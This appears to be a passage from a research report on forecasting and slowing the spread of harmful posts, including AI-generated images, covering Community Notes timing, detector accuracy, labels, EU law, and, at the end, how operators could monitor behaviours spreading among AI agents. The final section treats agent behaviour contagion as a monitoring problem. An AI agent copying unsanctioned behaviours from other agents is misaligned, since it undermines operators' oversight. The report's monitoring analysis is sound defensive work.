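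A platform can also review fast-rising posts separately. *QUEST* (2021), which simulates review queues, suggests reviewing most of the content above a high percentile of views, because a harmful post can reach a broad audience before anyone takes it down.

### Whether a response can arrive in time

Forecasting is usually faster than human review. Zhao and colleagues' model made useful predictions within ten minutes, while people often need hours to find a misleading post and agree on what is wrong with it.

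*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) measured how quickly about 5,000 tweets gained views. *Better with Experience* (2026) timed Community Notes on health posts, and Chrysidis and colleagues timed them on the AI-generated posts in CONVEX. The table compares the medians.

| Event | Median time |
|---|---|
| Tweet gets half of its first-day views | 80 minutes after posting |
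| Someone proposes a note on a health post | 6.1 to 7.1 hours after posting |
| Someone proposes a note on an AI-generated video | 11.3 hours after posting |
| Someone proposes a note on an AI-generated image | 11.7 hours after posting |
| Raters reach a verdict on a health note | 6.4 to 7.3 hours after the proposal |

Fewer than 4% of the tweets took longer than eleven hours to get half of their first-day views. A typical tweet therefore reaches most of its audience in less time than it takes for someone to propose a note on a typical AI-generated image. Ordinary readers see a proposed note only after enough raters with different views agree that it is helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one.

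View counts typically rose by a factor of 3.75 between about 20 minutes and 24 hours after posting, so a team that stopped a typical tweet at 20 minutes would prevent about 73% of its first-day views. If the team waited until 80 minutes, it would prevent half.

Typical tweets are a poor guide to viral ones because most get very few views. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied posts that did attract attention, comparing 6,757 posts that received notes in 2023 with weighted averages of similar posts that didn't. A note reduced later reposts by 46.1%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared.

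Notes reduced reposts much more when they appeared early. Notes that appeared within 1 to 12 hours cut total reposts by 24.9%. Those that appeared after 47 hours cut them by 0.1%, and the posts gained slightly more views than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to something people had forgotten.

AI is now speeding up notes. CONVEX ends in January 2026, only a few months after X admitted AI writers, so the eleven-hour delay in its data may be longer than today's. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since then. When their system and another writer both wrote a note on the same post, the system's note came first 60% of the time. But the median post in the system's largest feed was already three hours old when it reached the system, and human raters still have to approve each note, which takes about ten ratings.

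Automatic detection could save some of the time people take to notice that a post is AI-generated, but detectors get worse as image generators improve. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on images from 2023 to 2025. RINE, a specialised detector, recognised 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The detection rate of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. Gemma 3 also had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to help label the images. False alarms stayed roughly level.

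The most accurate system in the test, GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of real ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 images were AI-generated, it would catch 55 of them and wrongly flag about 135 real ones. A team that applied a virality forecast only to flagged images would therefore miss nearly half of the AI-generated ones. Newer models may well do better, but a detector that nobody updates will probably keep losing accuracy.

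Chung and colleagues argue that defenders should look for signs that appear before a message spreads, such as coordination between accounts. That could give defenders more time to respond to organised campaigns, but it wouldn't help with a video that one person posts and strangers share.

### What slows a harmful post down

AI labels are one of the mildest responses, and they seem to do little to limit spread. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only mentioned AI hardly changed whether people intended to engage with those posts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports similar results from an experiment with 3,861 British adults, in which the label made a news article seem less accurate but had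 limited other effects.

Labels can also mislead people. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment in which labelling AI-generated images made people more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images. If only a third of deepfakes on sensitive subjects are labelled, the other two-thirds may seem more credible because they have no label.

Community Notes give a reason to doubt a particular claim, which may be why they have more effect. Slaughter and colleagues found that likes fell by 44.1% after a note appeared, almost as much as reposts, while views fell by only 13.5%. Notes also shortened repost chains by more than the drop in reposts would explain. They may have had the most effect on people who didn't follow the original poster.

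A platform can also slow resharing by asking people to think first. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested three kinds of prompt on participants who had chosen to share disinformation. Between 66% and 78% still wanted to share it afterwards, depending on the prompt.

Small changes in sharing can add up over a cascade. If each share leads to 0.9 others on average, one starting share grows to ten in total. A prompt that stopped a quarter of shares would lower the average to 0.675 and the total to about three. However, the study measured what people said they would do, and users of a real platform might learn to dismiss the prompt.

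A stronger response is to pause a post's distribution until someone has reviewed it. No published trial appears to have tested this. If a platform used the forecast alone, reviewing the 56,500 flagged posts at three minutes each would take 2,825 hours, or about 350 eight-hour shifts. If a perfect filter for harm first reduced these to 1,130 posts, the review would take about seven shifts.

Platforms already rely heavily on removing posts and demoting them (showing them to fewer people). The DSA requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only Instagram's entries were detailed enough to break down for synthetic media. Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of the content in those entries. The entries don't include how far the content had spread beforehand, so we can't tell from them how much the decisions achieved.

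Combining measures could do more than any single measure. In 2022, Bak-Coleman and colleagues used epidemic models to simulate combinations of measures against misinformation on Twitter. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) note in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* that the 2022 model tracked total engagement but had no follower network or ranked feed. It therefore couldn't show how a measure's effect depends on who sees what.

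Pisani and colleagues built a model that separates what people see from how they react, and fitted it to five years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets. They simulated accuracy prompts, "prebunking" (warning people about misinformation in advance) and a chronological feed. All three modestly reduced retweeting, but only the chronological feed reduced the separation between audiences. The model takes the politicians' and outlets' posts as given and uses monthly totals, so it can't show how any of these measures would affect a single video in its first hour.

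### The costs of acting on a forecast

False alarms harm the people whose posts are flagged. Real footage of a protest or an earthquake may spread as quickly as a fake, and a platform that pauses a witness's video for two hours may keep people from seeing it when it matters most. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could also punish platforms they dislike by selectively enforcing a duty to detect manipulation. They suggest that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordination and have a process for correcting mistakes.

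The choice of early sign affects privacy too. Counting communities requires a network map, which, unlike a list of sharing times, can reveal people's politics or religion. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, advise that a platform that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a formal assessment of the effects on data protection. They also recommend data minimisation, or collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires. Data minimisation is a reason to prefer a model based on speed if it works nearly as well as one based on communities.

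A platform that acts on its forecasts also distorts the data it needs for later ones. Suppose a model flags 1,000 fast-spreading posts, 600 of which would have gone viral, and the platform stops them all. Its records now contain 1,000 fast-spreading posts that did not go viral. A new model trained on those records would associate fast spread with a lower chance of going viral.

The platform could leave a random 5% of the flagged posts alone. About 30 of those 50 posts would go viral, which would show that the original signal still worked. It couldn't reasonably do this with seriously harmful posts, but it could estimate what would have happened to them without its action, as Slaughter and colleagues did by comparing posts that had a note with similar ones that didn't. Either way, it would need to record every action it took and when, because even a mild one can change how a post spreads.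 For example, a model that treats long chains of reposts as a sign of growth would learn a misleading pattern from posts whose chains a note had cut short.

### Harms that need no audience

Monitors can't judge how urgent a harmful output is from a forecast that it will never go viral, even if the forecast is correct. A fake nude image of a pupil can do serious harm if thirty classmates see it, and someone can use one for blackmail without posting it at all. Working instructions for a weapon can do serious harm if just one capable person reads them.

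Spread can still make these harms worse, since each new viewer of an intimate image adds to the injury and each copy gives the platform another one to remove. But the platform would have to act on the first report, whatever the early sharing figures were.

A developer is better placed to stop a harmful image than to stop most other viral content, because it sees both the request and the output. It can refuse to make the image without knowing who would share it. Monitoring becomes useful when the requests themselves spread among users, as requests for Grok to undress people did.

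### What EU law requires companies to watch

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The companies publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as lengthy and often hard to understand.

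The DSA lets each platform choose its measures, as long as they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one option. A platform has to consider how illegal content spreads, but the law doesn't require it to forecast how individual posts will spread.

Developers have duties at an earlier stage, when content is made. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity, which exempts many ordinary social media users. China and California have also passed laws on marking or disclosing AI-generated content. Article 50 covers how content is made and presented, so it doesn't require developers to find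 out how far an output has spread.

The line between developers and platforms is becoming less clear. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Bruns explains that the DSA has no separate category for AI services. The listing requires OpenAI to consider systemic risks from how people use ChatGPT. Those risks could arguably include false or illegal material that people make with ChatGPT and post elsewhere, although OpenAI can't see most of its spread.

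### What monitoring AI agents would take

Agents are easier to trace than people because their inputs can show exactly what they read before they acted. An operator that kept those inputs could tell whether an agent copied a behaviour from another agent or arrived at it independently. But no single company would have the full record for a site like Moltbook. The site's operator sees the posts, each model's developer sees only the agents that run on its own servers, and agents on downloaded models may leave no record with any developer. The records could also contain private messages and files belonging to the agents' owners, so sharing them would raise the same privacy problem as sharing a map of people's contacts.

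The operator would also need to test how agents respond. Baumann and Starnini showed that these tests have to vary both the post and the number of contacts an agent has. With the results, researchers can calculate how far the post would spread on any network without querying the model again, so an operator could compare several ways of connecting its agents before releasing them.

Suppose tests show that a behaviour will take over a network of 10,000 agents if 600 of them start with it. If the operator then finds 400 agents doing it, the danger depends on how they began. If all 400 started independently, another 200 could be enough for the behaviour to take over. If two agents started it and 398 copied them, the behaviour is spreading far more easily than the tests predicted, and the operator should stop relying on the figure of 600.

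There may be little time to work this out. If agents check for messages every 30 minutes and the number with the behaviour doubles at each check, that number would grow from 10 to 640 in three hours. But the operator can change every agent's instructions at once, which no platform can do with people. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all the spread. An operator could include such a warning from the start, without a forecast.
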